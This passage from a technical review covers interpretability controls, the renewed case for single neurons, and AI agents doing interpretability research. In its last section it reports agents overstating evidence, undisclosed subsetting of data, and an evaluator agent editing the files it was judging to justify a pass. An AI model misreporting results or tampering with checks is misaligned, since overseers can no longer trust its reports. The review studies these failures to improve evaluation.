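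Random layers may also make activations look sparser than their inputs. When Heap and colleagues passed word vectors through a small random network, SAEs needed fewer active latents to reconstruct the outputs than to reconstruct the inputs. The team found some evidence for both explanations and left open which matters more. The type of data probably matters too. In 2024, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues found that SAEs extracted structure considerably better from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that meaningful concepts in language tend to be rare, which suits an SAE, while a useful chess concept such as a knight fork may not be rare.

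An experiment in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* used linear probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from a small Pythia model's activations for their names, and measured how much the input contributed to the result. The word embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation, and still explained about 38% after passing through random layers. The trained model's final layers did modestly better than the random ones, but the difference was about 25 standard deviations, far too large to be chance. The model had therefore learned something about geography in its later layers, though much less than one would infer from the raw score.

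### Explanations as statistical estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes to treat every explanation as an estimate, with a stated uncertainty, and to test it against explicit alternatives. For an untrained-network control, the researcher applies the method to B random networks and computes

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well as the trained one) / (B + 1)

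If three of 100 random networks match the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty random networks are enough to bring p below the usual threshold of 0.05 if none of them matches the trained one.

The paper applied this test to BERT, a language model from 2018, using 100 random versions of it. Probes that predicted whether a film review was positive did better than chance at every layer, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. For part-of-speech tagging, only the middle layers were distinguishable. The other layers may still contain plenty of information about parts of speech, since much of it is already in the word embeddings and the test measures what the trained layers add.

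The paper also acknowledges that passing the test is weak evidence for an explanation. Suppose two components each copy the input, and the output is on if either component is on. Ablating just one of them does not change the output, so the first alone, the second alone and the pair all look like complete circuits. A random network would probably not show the behaviour, so each of the three explanations could pass an untrained-network control. To choose between them, a researcher has to force each component on in turn while the input is off. The output comes on both times, which only the two-component circuit predicts. According to the paper, having several incompatible explanations that fit equally well is a more fundamental problem than false positives from random networks.

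The paper exempts exploratory work, which generates hypotheses instead of testing them. This matters for SAEs because some of the best evidence for them comes from open-ended searches.

### Randomising the SAE

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, February 2026) kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the SAE. One baseline fixed the latents' directions at random values. Another fixed the weights that determine which inputs activate each latent, also at random values. A third let the directions move but kept their cosine similarity with the random starting point at 0.8 or more.

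Most comparisons with fully trained SAEs were close: 0.87 against 0.90 for automated interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting a concept with one latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing one fact without disturbing others.

These near-ties come mainly from the third baseline, which is less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can also have a cosine of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to the starting one, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in the main model's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so a limit of 0.6 left the latents a lot of room to learn. Completely fixed directions did clearly worse at editing, scoring 0.57–0.62 against 0.72–0.74. They also explained 58% of the variance in one comparison, against 85% for the fully trained SAE. But they matched the trained SAE at detecting concepts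 in at least one setting, which casts more doubt on concept detection as a measure than on the others.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested four SAE designs on artificial data with 3,200 known features. When some features were much rarer than others, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all common ones. The fourth recovered 43%. They describe their results as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

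### What each control can separate

A good result can come from the data, the architecture, the training, or the interpretability method itself. No single control separates all four.

| What the researcher randomises | If the result survives, it may come from |
|---|---|
| All the network's weights | The text or the architecture |
| All the weights except the word embeddings | The text, the architecture or the learned embeddings |
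| The probe's labels | The probe's ability to memorise |
| Part of the SAE | The parts that could still learn, or an undemanding score |

The choice of random weights also affects the comparison. Heap and colleagues found that weights redrawn at the same scale as the trained ones gave results closer to the trained model's than the original starting weights did.

Some controls test a specific alternative explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning would lead to success when patched back in. Earlier states succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One control gave all states at the same position the same random label, and another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in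 the main analysis beat the second control, so they were detecting more than position. The average margin was 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in the other, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Why so cheap a test was not routine

| Method | In use from | Control | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps for deep image classifiers | 2013 | Random weights, October 2018 | About five years |
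| Probes on intermediate layers | 2016 | Untrained networks by 2018; random labels, September 2019 | Two to three years |
| SAEs on language models | December 2022 | One-layer random model, October 2023; models up to 6.9 billion parameters, January 2025 | Ten months; about two years |

Compute requirements explain little of this. Anyone who could compute a saliency map in 2013 could have computed one for a random network, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that several such controls need at most one extra run of the model. SAEs take more compute because the researcher has to train another one on the random network, but Korznikov and colleagues trained each of theirs in only about 12 hours on a single GPU.

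The idea also did not depend on a recent discovery. Adebayo and colleagues cite work from 2011, two years before the first saliency maps in the table, on how well random networks can serve as a starting point for classification.

A more likely reason is that the results looked right. Adebayo and colleagues note that visual appeal often guided the design of saliency methods, and warn of confirmation bias when people read highlighted edges as an explanation. When a map highlights the bird, a researcher has little reason to suspect that a random network would produce the same map. For SAEs, the 2023 comparison had favoured them, which may have made another one seem unnecessary. Researchers may also have expected little credit for running the control, since one that confirms a result is rarely a finding in its own right. None of the papers records why earlier researchers left the control out,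 so these explanations are guesses.

Controls seem to spread once someone has turned them into a procedure that others can copy. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), which introduces a new image classifier, repeats the layer-by-layer randomisation from 2018 and reports that the classifier's maps changed as they should. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, presents control tasks as a baseline for probes.

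## Single neurons: an early premise retested in 2026

Researchers turned to SAEs because they believed a model's own neurons were too confusing to study one at a time. This belief rested on a few results from 2020 to 2023, mostly from one image classifier and some older language models. From late 2025, several teams went back to the neurons of newer models and found many of them much easier to interpret than the early results suggested. Researchers still disagree about how much easier, and how much of a model anyone could understand by studying single neurons.

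### How researchers gave up on neurons

In the 2010s, researchers found many neurons that matched recognisable concepts and some that didn't. *Zoom In* (2020), an essay by Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and others on the image classifier InceptionV1, described the best-known exception, a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

Such a neuron might have a hidden theme. *What are polysemantic neurons?* gives "sleekness" as an example. If the neuron detected sleek things, images generated to activate it strongly should include snakes or ferrets as well as cats and cars. Researchers who generated such images for neurons of this kind got only cats and cars.

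The essay also described a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of neurons that detected dogs. Olah and Cammarata took this to mean that the network was storing the car feature in a combination of unrelated neurons, and that later neurons could recover it. The field got the idea of superposition from this circuit.

The evidence looked worse in language models. Bricken and colleagues rated neurons from their one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median neuron scored 0. A 0 meant the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about the neuron, as Cammarata explained in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). Five months before that rating, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues had GPT-4 write short explanations of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, then scored each explanation by how well a model could use it to predict the neuron's activations (*Language models can explain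 neurons in language models*, 2023). By their most generous measure, roughly 5,000 of the 307,000 neurons (about 1.7%) counted as interpretable.

In a summary under the same title, OpenAI noted that a short explanation could score poorly because the neuron represented many concepts, or because it represented a single concept for which people have no word. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) cast doubt on the high scores too. It checked the explanations to which the method assigned the most confidence, and found high error rates and little evidence that the neurons had the causal role the explanations implied.

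Other results from 2023 were mixed. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) found one neuron that responded to French text and another that responded to six unrelated phrases. Anthropic had also tried to make neurons easier to interpret by changing a model's architecture. According to *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, a discussion of that work, the change succeeded but hurt performance. An extra normalisation step restored performance but may have reintroduced superposition through small activations.

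SAEs seemed to offer a way around these problems. When Anthropic announced the results of Bricken and colleagues, it wrote that, for the first time, the next main obstacle to interpreting large language models was "engineering rather than science".

### The car circuit, six years later

Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, has changed his mind about the car circuit. He writes that it was the only one of its kind that he and Olah showed, that he never saw another, and that he knows of no other published example. He now thinks the circuit is ordinary generalisation, and that the network wasn't storing anything there, because no later neuron recovers the car from that combination of dog neurons.

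The lack of a second example could mean that nobody looked, or that people looked and found nothing. Only a failed search would count against superposition in InceptionV1. The toy models of Elhage and colleagues also supported the theory, independently of the car circuit.

Cammarata's stronger evidence comes from training new versions of InceptionV1. In the original, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. He kept the model's size and training data the same but added architectural improvements that other researchers had since designed to help deep layers learn. With these changes, 99–100% of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret.

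He then varied the model's size by a factor of 300. If a network mixes unrelated things in one neuron when it runs out of neurons, smaller versions should do so more often. Instead, their neurons covered broader concepts. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one had separate neurons for particular kinds.

Cammarata's work directly tests an explanation that researchers had mostly taken for granted, but it covers only one family of image classifiers, and he describes his essay as an informal working hypothesis. When he retrains the original architecture, its deep layers are still messy, so the researchers of 2020 were right that those neurons were hard to read. If he is correct, their mistake was to blame superposition and to expect the same problem in other networks.

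Clear neurons don't rule out superposition either, a distinction *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* makes in its title. Even if every neuron in a network represented a clear concept, the network could still store further features in combinations of neurons.

Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits that about 90% of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Each neuron has two poles, one for positive activations and one for negative activations.

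He argues that many neurons that look polysemantic have grown outwards from one starting point, a process he calls recursive generalisation. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron would struggle to guess the connection.

### A baseline that measured the wrong numbers

Before Cammarata's essay appeared, Arora, Wu and colleagues had found a problem in the evidence against neurons. Their paper, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), showed that earlier comparisons between neurons and SAE features had used the wrong part of the MLP.

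In recent language models, an MLP block first computes one activation per neuron and then mixes these activations into its output:

h = SiLU(W_gate x) × (W_up x), multiplied entry by entry

output = W_down h

Here x is the block's input and SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU. Each entry of h is the activation of one neuron. The down projection matrix, W_down, turns h into a shorter list, which the model adds to the running total it passes to later layers.

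Earlier work on circuits had compared SAE features with the entries of the MLP output, which aren't neurons. Suppose only one neuron matters for a task, and the down projection turns its activation into (2, −1, 3). A circuit of neurons needs one part, while a circuit of output entries needs three. In Llama 3.1 8B, one neuron can spread over 4,096 entries, so circuits built from the outputs were bound to look large.

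Arora and colleagues measured the difference on a benchmark for subject–verb agreement. The model should prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents", and the reverse after "The parent". Harder versions put other words between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". For each of four sentence types, they used 300 sentence pairs to find a circuit and 40 new pairs to test it.

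They scored every candidate part by its estimated effect on the choice of verb and kept the highest-scoring ones. To test the resulting circuit, they replaced everything outside it with average activations and computed

faithfulness = (d(circuit) − d(nothing)) / (d(full model) − d(nothing))

where d is the model's score for the right verb minus its score for the wrong one, averaged over the test sentences. The value d(nothing) is what remains when they replace every candidate part. If d is 5.0 for the full model, 1.0 for nothing and 4.6 for the circuit, faithfulness is 3.6/4.0, or 0.9. A second measure, completeness, uses the same formula after removing the circuit and keeping the rest. It should be close to zero, because otherwise parts outside the circuit can also do the job.

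Switching from MLP outputs to neuron activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller at similar faithfulness. This closed most of the size gap with circuits built from SAE features, though the neuron circuits were still somewhat larger.

The rest of the gap came from the scoring method. Integrated Gradients, a standard method from 2017, estimates a neuron's importance by averaging gradients at several points between two inputs. Arora and colleagues used ten points, which meant ten backward passes through the model. They then tried RelP, a method from 2025 that needs only one pass. RelP fixes some of the quantities that vary with the input, such as attention weights, at their values for the given input, and takes the gradient of this simpler model.

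RelP also corrects for double counting. A neuron's activation is a product of two numbers, one from W_gate and one from W_up. If the numbers are 3 and 2, the product is 6, but multiplying each number by its own gradient gives 6 twice, a total of 12. RelP halves each gradient, so the total credit is 6.

With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, counting the same neuron at two words as two. Neurons now did about as well as SAE features, even though RelP was also used with the SAEs. The hundredfold difference between activations and outputs also appeared in two Gemma 2 models.

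A small circuit can still be hard to read. Arora and colleagues looked up automatic descriptions of the neurons in one agreement circuit and found that some were poor. One neuron responded to plural nouns in several languages, but its description was about words for "qualities or categories". Another responded to plural subjects in English, but its description mentioned only "direct references to objects or concepts". The researchers could see both patterns by reading examples, so these neurons were easier to interpret than their descriptions suggested.

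The researchers also traced how a chat version of the model answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The method selected 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". When they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capitals of other states. Changing five of the six groups altered the model's top answer. In most of 50 such questions, changing a single neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital. This is good evidence about the 23 neurons, but the researchers chose them knowing what they hoped to find, and the evidence doesn't cover the other 234.

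### What neurons do in newer models

In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a technical companion to Cammarata's essay. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs called experts. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the experts the router chose, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

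Most of a neuron's influence therefore comes from its strongest activations, and these were also the easiest to describe. Tigges and colleagues grouped each neuron's activations into "modes" according to which other parts of the model drove them and which parts they affected. Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest.

The researchers then had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write descriptions, and tested whether the descriptions made correct predictions. A language model given a description could tell text that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Text on a related subject would be harder to tell apart than random text. In a more demanding test, the researchers replaced a neuron's strong activations with values predicted from its description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off. Their claim is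 more modest than the title of Cammarata's essay, since they say that some neurons are "genuinely polysemantic".

Most of these tests concern one neuron at a time. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, looked for small groups that work together in Llama 3.1 8B:

1. For each of ten million prompts, they estimated which neurons had most influence on the next token.
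2. They linked neurons that appeared together more often than their individual frequencies would predict.
3. They divided the resulting network of links into groups.
4. On new prompts, they tested whether removing a group changed the prediction, and whether keeping the group while removing nearly all the other neurons in its layers preserved it.

One group of six neurons, spread across six layers, makes the model choose a word beginning with a vowel after "an". For "Diagnostic services play an", the model predicted "essential", but with the six neurons removed it predicted "crucial". The researchers measured changes in the model's predictions with KL divergence, which is zero when the predicted probabilities stay the same. On random prompts ending in "an", removing the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99. Removing the other 86,010 neurons in those layers, except four that rank among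 the most influential on more than 20% of all prompts, gave only 0.053.

Removing any one of the six neurons had almost no effect, because the others could compensate. A researcher who removed neurons one at a time would have concluded that none of them mattered.

#### What a neuron reads and what it writes

Two posts by Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap, from Anthropic's fellowship programme, suggest why neurons had looked so confusing. Most early studies examined which texts activate a neuron. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) also examined what the neuron adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for a question about password-cracking software and for a question about the author of a Gospel. The questions are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron adds "John" to the output, for John the Ripper and John the evangelist.

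Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Changing a fact usually meant changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

The 1% figure measures something different from what researchers asked about in 2020. A neuron could contribute one concept in one text and an unrelated concept in another without contributing both at once. This may not matter to someone using neurons to follow a single prediction, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to give each neuron a fixed label.

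The companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), reports tests of neurons on practical tasks. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. SAE probes also did worse than simple classifiers in the tests described earlier. But neurons are already part of the model, so they need no training. Steering with neurons worked about as well as steering with trained methods, and neurons helped auditors find behaviours that researchers had hidden in models by fine-tuning.

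#### Neurons inside the tools that replaced them

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) looked for neurons among the features learned by transcoders. Transcoders are relatives of SAEs that learn to reproduce an MLP's output from its input while using only a few features at a time. Researchers had adopted them partly because they thought neurons were too polysemantic. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that many transcoder features are close copies of single neurons, with nearly the same input and output directions.

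Across 13 public transcoders, these copies made up a large share of the active features in late layers, often about half or more, but were much rarer in early layers. They were also more likely than other features to reappear when the researchers retrained a transcoder from a different random start. Copies of neurons made up 78% of the features that reappeared in their smallest transcoder, but 48% in the largest, which had about a million features. Their summary that only such copies recur is therefore too strong for large transcoders.

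The same paper has some of the best evidence that individual neurons don't capture everything. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski chose the transcoder feature and the neuron that best detected it. In the text that activated each most strongly, the feature responded to the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, and the neuron in almost none. Yet the neurons' average probing score was 0.988, where 1 is perfect. A neuron can apparently separate a phrase from other text well without representing that phrase, so a high probing score is weak evidence of what the neuron represents.

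### Objections to the new results

The broadest challenge came from inneratom-ai's *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026). The group took the 2.9% rise in loss from Tigges and colleagues as a limit and measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep to stay within it. In all four families of ordinary (dense) models, larger models needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total.

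| Dense model family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons kept per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number in that share grew about twentyfold. The limit of a 2.9% rise in loss may exaggerate this growth a little. Larger models usually start with a lower loss, so the same percentage rise allows a smaller absolute increase. That is unlikely to explain the twentyfold growth.

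These counts are compatible with the 200 neurons that Arora and colleagues found. Their circuit explains only the choice between a singular and a plural verb, while the larger counts cover everything the model does to predict a token. But the larger counts limit how useful clear neurons can be. Even if each of 286,000 neurons had a perfect label, nobody could read that many labels for every token, so researchers would still need to group or summarise them.

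The limited coverage of small groups of neurons supports the same conclusion. Shilov and colleagues could explain at least one layer's contribution for only 10.3% of new prompts, and contributions from at least 12 layers for 3.3%. They think some of the remaining prompts may not depend on small groups at all, and that their search may have missed the right group for others.

inneratom-ai also questioned the figure of 92.2%. The model has a shared expert that processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. Counting the shared expert as well, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under their rule, instead of 7.8%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked unusually selective partly because the router had already sorted the tokens. The group hasn't yet made this check on the model that Goodfire used, and it expects the effect there might differ.

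#### What counts as one concept

The estimate that 90% of neuron poles have one job depends on how broad a job can be. Cammarata describes a neuron for the *Titanic* that also activates, more weakly, on other voyages and steam engines. Readers might count this as one concept or three. Cammarata acknowledges that the estimate changes with this choice and with how many weak activations one includes, and advises against treating it as precise.

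Shabalin and Piotrowski measured how weak activations affect interpretability. At their strongest activations, neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features. When the researchers sampled from the whole range of activations, neurons were noticeably harder to interpret. The two camps can therefore disagree about polysemantic neurons even when they study the same ones.

Better tools can also reveal a connection that worse ones missed. Some of the *Titanic* neuron's apparently unrelated activations came just before the word "boat", but Cammarata's tool had looked only at the text before them. But a determined reader can find a theme in almost any list, such as "sleekness" for cats and cars. The tests by Tigges and colleagues help guard against this, because a description that fits only past examples should fail to predict new ones. inneratom-ai plans a labelling study to test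 the 90% claim.

The test texts matter as well as the labels. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) pointed out that researchers want interpretability most for unexpected behaviour. The post asked for tests on gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns that a model must learn from its prompt. That request dates from 14 November 2026, so it's too early to call those experiments neglected.

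### Which tests were missing, and which were overlooked

The story of neurons is easy to tell as one long-missing experiment, but several different things happened.

| Test | Earlier work | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a second circuit like the one with the car | None published, to Cammarata's knowledge | Unrun, or run without success and not reported |
| Building circuits from neuron activations and comparing them with SAE circuits | Researchers had used the activations in 2023, but for other purposes | Run late |
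| Describing every neuron in a large language model | GPT-2 XL in 2023, Llama 3.1 8B in 2024 | Run, but with little effect on research into circuits |
| Checking the 90% estimate with an independent labelling study | None reported by inneratom-ai | Planned in November 2026 |

Many researchers kept studying individual neurons. Shilov and colleagues cite work from 2021 that treated neurons as detectors of text patterns, and work from 2024 on neurons that regulate a model's confidence. Another group found sets of neurons that handle arithmetic. Choi, Huang and colleagues released descriptions of every neuron in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (October 2024). By automated measures, the descriptions were similar in quality to a human expert's.

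Arora and colleagues interpreted their Texas circuit using those descriptions, which came from Transluce, the research organisation where they did much of their work. The correction to the baseline therefore came partly from people who had kept working on neurons while much of the field was improving SAEs.

#### Could someone have done this in 2023?

Part of the 2026 retest could have been run in 2023. Bricken and colleagues trained their main SAE on neuron activations that year, so researchers already knew how to collect them, and Integrated Gradients was six years old. Anyone with a small public model could have looked for an agreement circuit made of neurons.

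The comparison with SAE circuits became possible in March 2024, when the first SAE circuits appeared. From then on, a team could have found most of the hundredfold improvement with existing methods by using activations instead of outputs. Closing the remaining gap required RelP, a 2025 method that built on older ideas.

A pilot experiment can take little work once the software exists. *Do we need sparsity afterall* describes a test on neurons in Gemma-2-2B that took one applicant to a research programme about 20 hours. When the applicant kept only the most influential neurons, their activations often became interpretable, though this result is tentative.

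Other parts of the 2026 evidence would have been much harder to get earlier. Tigges and colleagues used AI agents to investigate neurons, and Shone and Dunlap read the neurons' outputs with a tool that Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues introduced in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The models had also changed. Arora and colleagues suggest that the newer MLP design, which multiplies two lists of numbers together, may let a model hold more features while keeping its activations sparse. If so, the same test on GPT-2 might have given a worse result for neurons and strengthened the case for SAEs.

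In 2025, Anthropic's work on circuits built from transcoders also seemed to settle the question, reporting that neurons did worse than transcoders on both reconstruction and prediction. Arora and colleagues point out that this comparison kept only the most active neurons, and that the Anthropic team never tried neurons with its own gradient-based method for tracing circuits. Shabalin and Piotrowski got the same poor result for Gemma 3 4B when they kept only the most active neurons. When they then trained one matrix to adjust the combined output of those neurons, the model's predictions stayed closer to the original than with transcoders.

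## AI research agents: what happens when experiments become cheap

Some of the follow-ups described so far would have taken one person a few days or weeks, yet they went unrun for years, perhaps because researchers had too little time. AI agents offer a way to test this explanation. These are language models that plan a task, run code and act on the results with little supervision. If proposals went unrun for lack of time, agents should clear much of the backlog.

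Whether agents clear the backlog isn't a clean test of whether labour was the obstacle. Chenhao Tan (2025), in the talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, argued that the bottleneck moved that year from running experiments to reviewing agents' work and deciding whether to trust it. If so, agents have had little time to clear the backlog. An agent that makes mistakes also saves less labour if somebody has to check everything it does. If the backlog remains, labour may never have been the obstacle, or agents may have moved the labour from running experiments to checking them.

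### How an interpretability agent works

Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built an agent that explains what each part of a known circuit does. One of their tasks uses sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 Small completes with "Mary". This task is called indirect object identification (IOI), and earlier researchers had traced it to a set of attention heads. The agent receives 20 such sentences and one head, and works in rounds:

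1. It reads the results of the previous experiments.
2. It writes three to five hypotheses about what the head does.
3. It chooses new experiments, writes any sentences they need, and calls tools that ordinary software runs.
4. When it needs no more experiments, it returns a short description of the head with the main evidence.

One tool shows where the head attends. Another, the logit lens, converts activations from the middle of the model into a prediction of the next word. A third, activation patching, copies the head's output from one sentence into the model's run on another. If the predicted name changes, the head was carrying information about the name. The agent tested whether one head depended on the act of giving by writing a new sentence in which Sarah talks to someone instead of giving them something. The agent averaged 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls per component.

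More ambitious systems also choose the hypothesis and write the code. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which people set the goal and the criteria for success. One agent then proposes hypotheses on a topic, and another tests them with a library of 32 interpretability methods. A third checks that the reported numbers come from completed experiments and that the conclusion holds when the method, dataset or model changes. A fourth decides what to revise.

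### Repeating published findings

Wang and colleagues tested Mechanist on 16 recent papers covering nine interpretability topics. They compared it with Claude Code, a general coding agent, and AI Scientist, an earlier system for automating research. Each system received only the claim to be tested, without the paper or its code. Three human experts scored each attempt.

| Dimension | Mechanist's score from human experts |
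|---|---|
| Use of data | 87.2% |
| Experimental design | 83.3% |
| Execution | 92.2% |
| Analysis of results | 86.5% |

Mechanist's scores were about 9–13% higher than Claude Code's and 31–38% higher than AI Scientist's. The scores measure how well each system did the research, not what share of its claims held up. Part of Mechanist's advantage was knowledge of the field. When a steering experiment called for a particular method, Mechanist used it, while Claude Code substituted another. AI Scientist often used up its budget dealing with missing software and unusual file layouts. AI judges saw smaller gaps than the human experts did, and put Mechanist first in only five of the nine topics.

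A system that has been exposed to a claim can infer which result to expect. Haklay and colleagues show why matching a published explanation is weak evidence that an agent can do research. Across six circuit tasks, their agent seemed competitive with the published human analyses. But it did no better than the same language model, Claude Opus 4.1, when given a fixed batch of results and asked for an explanation in a single prompt.

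One problem was that the model could recall earlier findings. When asked about the IOI circuit without running any experiments, it listed individual heads and their published roles. During the analysis it never mentioned that it recognised the task, and it usually didn't use the original paper's vocabulary, so a reader would easily have missed this. For a less familiar circuit, it could guess a plausible mechanism from the task alone.

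To see how much the systems relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the experimental results:

result shown = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

Accuracy on indirect object identification (IOI) fell substantially once α passed 0.7, so memorization can't fully explain the model's performance. Below 0.7, accuracy barely fell, either because the model had memorized the answer or because it could still detect the pattern despite the noise.

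The published answers weren't always right either. One paper called a head in Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", but in 150 ordinary texts the previous token received the most attention only 42% of the time. An agent that disagreed with the paper would lose marks for what may be a better description.

Haklay and colleagues therefore tried a measure that needs no published explanation. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's predictions, so the researchers used the size of the change as the distance between heads. They then scored each grouping from −1 to 1, based on whether heads in the same group were closer to each other than to the rest. For IOI in GPT-2 Small, the experts' groups scored 0.21, the agent's averaged 0.03 and random groups averaged −0.28. The agent had found some real structure, though less than the experts. The measure doesn't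 show whether the agent's descriptions of the groups were correct.

This applies to the Mechanist results too. Using recent papers makes memorisation less likely, but a system with access to the claim can still predict what the evidence should look like.

### Finding a feature and showing that it matters

In *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026), an agent receives a concept, such as Portuguese or job postings, and must find the latent that best represents it among the 131,072 in a public SAE for Gemma-2-9B-IT. The agent writes test sentences, sees which latents respond, and submits one latent. Ten agents each attempted 20 tasks three times.

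Each submission gets three scores. The rank score compares how prominent the latent is with a reference latent chosen by experts:

rank score = 100 × 2r(expert) / (r(agent) + r(expert))

Here r is the latent's average rank when latents are sorted by how strongly they respond to texts about the concept. The activation score measures how well the latent separates those texts from others, including easily confused ones such as English sentences about Portuguese. The steering score measures how much more the concept appears in the model's writing when the latent's direction is added.

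| Score | Best agent | Experts' latents |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | 75.35 (Claude Opus 5) | 100 |
| Activation | 92.91 (Kimi K3) | 98.92 |
| Steering | 31.47 (Grok 4.6) | 57.75 |
| Average of the three | 65.82 (Kimi K3) | 85.56 |

The scores can differ widely for the same latent. GPT-5.6 Sol found a latent that separated Portuguese perfectly and steered slightly better than the experts' choice. But the latent's average position was about 643, compared with 13 for the experts' latent, so its rank score was 4.

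Agents could design good controls but sometimes misread the results. For the concept "cat", Claude Opus 5 found a latent that responded to sentences about cats, tested it on "copycat killer" and "catalytic converter", saw that it was detecting the letters, and rejected it. In one attempt to find a latent for Portuguese, the same model wrote matching sentences in Portuguese, Spanish and English, then submitted a latent that responded more strongly to the English (4.50) than to the Portuguese (3.81).

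Some of the gap between the agents and the experts may come from the benchmark. Its makers used the evaluation texts when they validated the experts' latents, but the agents never saw those texts. The makers also used a different procedure to set the steering strength for the agents' latents than for the experts'.

### Running the code instead of reading the report

A written report can hide this kind of mistake. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built an evaluation agent that runs a study's code, tries to repeat the experiment without seeing the report, and tests the finding on a new model or new data. They applied it to ten replications by an AI agent, ten agent studies of open-ended questions, and ten code repositories from human researchers. Human experts filled in the same yes-or-no checklists as the agent.

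In one replication of the IOI work, the agent wrote in its report that the evidence "strongly supports" its proposed circuit. But the circuit's score was −4.2% of the full model's, so on average it slightly favoured the wrong name. In another replication, the agent computed a key score on only the first 20 examples and didn't disclose this.

The evaluator caught 67 of the 87 problems the human experts found, and reported 51 more. It agreed with the experts on more than 80% of checks. Agreement fell to about 45% for versions that couldn't run the code, including some that saw only the report.

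The human repositories had many of the same faults. They passed 78.9% of the checks, compared with 75.0% for the agent's replications and 75.7% for its open-ended studies. They did much better on the check for reporting uncertainty, which six of the ten human repositories passed and none of the 20 agent studies did. The comparison covers care and reproducibility but not whether a study was worth doing. The three human experts also co-wrote the paper, and each study had only one expert reviewer.

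The evaluator also needs monitoring, because in early runs it sometimes edited the files it was judging to justify a pass, despite instructions not to.

### Have agents run the follow-ups that people left?

Published tests of agents in interpretability mostly repeat earlier work. Three of the circuits that Haklay and colleagues used are also among the ten replications by Bai and colleagues. Even an open-ended search can lead back to a known result. Goodfire's *you and your research agent* describes asking an agent to find interesting SAE features in a genomics model. The company's researchers already knew one of the features it found.

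The ten open-ended questions in *The Story is Not the Science* are exceptions. They include how a model detects sarcasm and why it struggles to produce a requested number of words. According to Bai and colleagues, nobody had done specific research on these questions. An agent then studied them, but the paper uses its studies to test the evaluator rather than to answer the questions.

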